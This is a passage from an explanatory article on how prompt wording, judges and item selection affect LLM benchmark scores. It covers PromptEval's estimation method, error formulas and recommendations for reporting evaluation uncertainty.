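A model can be consistent without being accurate. Qwen2-7B, the smallest model in the study, had low accuracy but the highest consistency across random seeds, 95.8% on AGIEval. Nalbandyan and colleagues argue that of two equally accurate models, the one that repeats the same wrong answers is preferable. Such a model suits users who need predictable behaviour, but users who check answers by asking again would be better off with a model whose mistakes vary, because differences between its answers would reveal them.

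The highest and lowest scores in a range depend heavily on which prompts the tester includes. One of the ten prompts lowered accuracy so sharply on two benchmarks that Nalbandyan and colleagues left it out of their later analysis to avoid exaggeration. Leaving it out is defensible, because it required a single-letter reply while some of the others asked for step-by-step reasoning. But the remaining prompts still differ in whether the replies include reasoning, and part of the reported range probably comes from that difference rather than from wording.

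### A hundred prompts for the price of two

The full distribution of scores across prompt templates is the most informative option, because a reader can take the average, the median or either end from it. Its main drawback is the number of model calls it requires. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so running them all under 100 templates takes 1.4 million calls. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the distribution from a small share of those calls.

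Suppose one subject has 250 items and 100 templates, which makes 25,000 possible combinations, and the budget is 500 calls. At each step, PromptEval picks one of the least-used templates and pairs it with one of the least-used items not yet tried with that template. After 500 calls, each template has been paired with five items and each item with two templates.

Five answers say little about a template, since four right out of five may only mean that the items were easy. PromptEval therefore estimates the quality of the templates and the difficulty of the items together, with a formula that educational testers use for pupils and exam questions:

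P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the quality of the template and β the difficulty of the item. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of a right answer. With θ = 0, an easy item (β = −2) has an 88% chance and a hard one (β = 2) has 12%. The program finds the values of θ and β that make the 500 observed answers most probable, which takes a laptop a few seconds. It then fills in the combinations it never ran:

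estimated score = (right answers observed + predicted probabilities for the other items) / number of items

If the model answered four of the five items tested with a template correctly, and the formula predicts an average of 70% on the other 245, the estimate for that template is (4 + 171.5)/250, or 70.2%. More elaborate versions also use features of the template, such as whether it contains colons or dashes, so results from one template improve the estimates for similar ones.

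Polo and colleagues tested the method on data for which they had run every combination. They could estimate the median accurately with 200 calls per subject, less than 1% of the total, but the extremes needed more. For MMLU as a whole, they report accurate estimates across 100 templates with as many calls as two ordinary runs. They suggest reporting the median as the typical result, the 5th percentile for users who know nothing about writing prompts, and the 95th for experts.

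In its simplest form, the formula assumes that a better template improves the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every item. The nonsense experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed that changing the prompt can help some items and hurt others. If these effects are scattered at random, they mostly cancel out in a template's estimated score. But if a template spoils only one kind of question, such as those with tables, its estimated score could be too high because the few calls made with it happened to miss those questions. Polo and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true distribution as the numbers of templates and items grow, but only if the formula is correct, so the tests on real data are the better reason to trust the method.

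Their MMLU data also help explain why researchers disagree about prompt sensitivity. Llama-3-70B came first among 15 open models under every template when scores were averaged over all subjects. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst template was typically about 10 points. Much of the effect cancels out across subjects, so a user who asks about only one field may see a larger effect than the overall score suggests.

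### The error of an average

An average over prompts is still an estimate, because other items or other prompts would have given a different result. To see how large the error is, treat each answer as 1 or 0 and split it into parts:

answer = overall accuracy + effect of the item + effect of the prompt + effect of this item with this prompt + chance in this run

Assume that the parts vary independently and that the tester runs N items under V prompts, R times each. The average of n independent values has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single value. The average contains N item effects, V prompt effects, NV combinations of the two, and NVR runs. Adding the four variances gives

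error² = σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(item with prompt)/(NV) + σ²(run)/(NVR)

The prompt term does not depend on N, the number of items. If a tester uses a single prompt that happens to score two points below average, adding items only makes the estimate of that lower score more precise.

If a model's accuracy is 80%, the variance of a single answer is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so testing it on 500 different items gives a standard error of √(0.16/500), or 1.8 points. If scores also vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points, using one prompt raises the total standard error to √(1.8² + 2²), or 2.7 points. The table compares this with other designs.

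| Design | Calls | Error from prompts | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one prompt | 500 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 5,000 items, one prompt | 5,000 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 500 items, all under each of ten prompts | 5,000 | 0.6 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| 500 items, 50 under each of ten prompts | 500 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

With a single prompt, even a million items would leave an error of 2 points, whereas ten prompts reduce it to 2/√10, or 0.6. The third design has a range because its total error depends on where the 0.16 comes from. If all of it comes from the difficulty of the items, asking the same items again doesn't help, and the total is 1.9. If half comes from chance and from combinations of item and prompt, the total is 1.5.

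The last design still runs each item only once, so it takes no more compute than an ordinary test. Mizrahi and colleagues used a similar method to estimate the average for OpenAI's models, drawing a random paraphrase for each example. The extra compute is therefore a fair objection to measuring a worst case or a full distribution, but not to replacing a single prompt with an average.

The terms that belong in the error depend on the claim. The error needs no item term if the claim is only about these 500 questions, and no prompt term if it is only about one prompt. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses the choice about the item term in *Expanding the AI evaluation toolbox with statistical models*, a February 2026 report. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, NIST treats accuracy on a benchmark's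 own questions and accuracy on the wider population of such questions as separate quantities. NIST also models variation between items separately from variation within them, and proposes checks on a test's design.

### What two models share

Testers who compare two models usually give both the same prompt. This removes the part of the prompt's effect that the models share (b in the earlier notation) but leaves the part specific to each model (c).

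Suppose again that prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points (a variance of 4), and that the two models share half of this variance. The shared half cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from the other. The remaining variances, 2 for each model, add up to 4, so the difference between the models has a prompt error of 2 points. A two-point lead under one common prompt is therefore no larger than a typical effect of the prompt. The error would be zero if the models shared all of the variance, and 2.8 points if they shared none. With half shared, ten common prompts would reduce the error to 0.6.

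For agents, the part specific to each model can be large. *Hidden Measurement Error* reanalyses Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, with results for 17 models under six harnesses. The effect of particular combinations of model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models are tested under the same harness, this adds an error of √2 × 3.5, or about 5 points, to the difference between their scores. The leaderboard's published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none once they include this effect. These figures cover whole harnesses, not just wording, and the extra error doesn't matter to a user who will run the models under the leaderboard's own harness.

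### How large is the prompt's share?

The 2 points in the example were an assumption, and *Hidden Measurement Error* found a smaller effect on MMLU, where average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. In a test with 200 items, three models and all four prompts, the items accounted for about 80% of the error variance and the prompts for 2.7%. With one prompt instead of four, the prompts' share would have been roughly 10%. These are shares of the error in an average score, so they don't contradict Brittlebench's estimate that prompts explain about half of the variation in individual answers.

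The 2.7% figure excludes a fifth prompt, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter. The length limit cut off many of the replies to it, and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share from 2.7% to 70%. The paper excludes this prompt because it changes the answer format, which is reasonable for measuring the effect of wording. But a tester who had used only that prompt would have had no other scores to reveal the problem.

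The same study compared ways to allocate a fixed number of calls. Asking each question three times under one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on the formula. Using every call on a new question worked well until the 200 questions ran out, after which the error stopped falling. Spreading further calls over more prompts roughly halved the error. The full MMLU has 14,000 questions, so a tester would run out much later, and the gain from extra prompts would also come later.

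When a judge model marks the replies, the choice of judge can matter far more than the wording of the prompt. In AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the judges accounted for 43.8% of the error variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. An error estimate that omits such sources gets worse as the data grow. On matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, the paper calculated 95% intervals using one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 matches, these intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the extra matches had narrowed them around the result for that one judge and prompt.

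Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, also found a small effect of the prompt. They had 16 models rate transcripts of maths lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of prompt explained about 2% of the variation in error, and the choice of model about 7%. This supports the view that changing the prompt seldom repairs a poor result, but it is weak evidence about benchmark scores because the study measured agreement with pupils' progress, not accuracy on questions with known answers. The 95% interval for the prompt's share also runs from 0 to 58%, so a large effect remains possible. Particular combinations of model, prompt and lesson explained another 14%, so the prompt did change individual ratings, but in different directions for different models and lessons.

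### Which prompts should count?

A model's average score depends on the mix of clean and malformed prompts. If a model gets 80% of clean questions right and 70% of misspelt ones, it averages 79% when a tenth of the prompts are misspelt and 75% when half are. Each average is correct for some group of users. A children's homework helper probably needs a different mix from a tool that receives its prompts from other software.

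Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, raise the same problem for the questions themselves. An ordinary score gives every question equal weight, as if the benchmark were a random sample of what people ask. In their illustration, seven of 12 questions are mathematical, so the model that is best at maths comes first, and a different weighting changes the order. On four real benchmarks, they found that reweighting the questions could shift a model's score by up to 10% and its rank by up to five places out of 14. They derived the weights from patterns in the models' results or drew them at random, without data on actual use, so the study can't show which weighting is right.

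Ailem and colleagues also found that models tend to succeed or fail on the same groups of questions. This makes the error formula less reliable, because it assumes that items are independent. In an extreme case, if 500 items consisted of 100 groups of five near-copies, and a model always got all five right or all five wrong, the error from the items would be 4 points instead of 1.8.

Few benchmarks define the population they are meant to represent. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. About 12% of the benchmarks took all their items from easily available data, and another 27% took some of them that way. Only 17% used any random sampling. The source of the items can limit what a score predicts. For example, the American competition exam AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers,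 and good results on it don't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

Bean and colleagues recommend including several phrasings of the same question. They don't say how to weight the phrasings, and Polo and colleagues call choosing templates the key remaining difficulty of their method. A company with records of its users' messages can sample prompts from them. Other testers can at least use an explicit rule, such as the grammar in FormatSpread, and fix the set of prompts before they see any results.

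Choosing in advance also removes an opportunity to cheat. *Hidden Measurement Error* reports that a developer tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. The paper estimates that 27 attempts would gain 56 rating points from luck alone if one judge model with one prompt did the scoring. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would cut the gain to 32.

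### What to disclose

Reports often leave out information readers need to judge a score. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. According to *Hidden Measurement Error*, SWE-bench and τ-bench publish scores without an interval, while MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test research and engineering work, give intervals that cover only variation between repeated runs. This variation is the last term in the error formula and often the smallest.

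An adequate entry for an invented benchmark could be quite short:

> Model X scored 79.6% on 500 items, averaged over ten templates that we fixed in advance. The standard error is 1.7 points, which covers the choice of items and templates. The model scored 81.0% with the standard template. Its lowest score with any template was 76.4%, and its highest was 82.6%. It answered 61% of items correctly under all ten templates. We counted the 0.8% of replies that were unreadable as wrong.

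Readers can't repeat the test unless the entry gives the full text of the templates and worked examples, the chat template, the model version, the company that served it, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort and the limit on reply length. They also need the extraction rule or the judge's instruction, some evidence that it marks replies correctly, and a list of any templates or replies the tester excluded, with the reasons.

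The most useful addition is a table with the result for every item under every template. Readers could then calculate whichever number they need, including the worst case and the number of answers that flipped between right and wrong. Developers who keep their questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them can still publish this table, because it needs only item numbers and a 1 or 0 for each answer.
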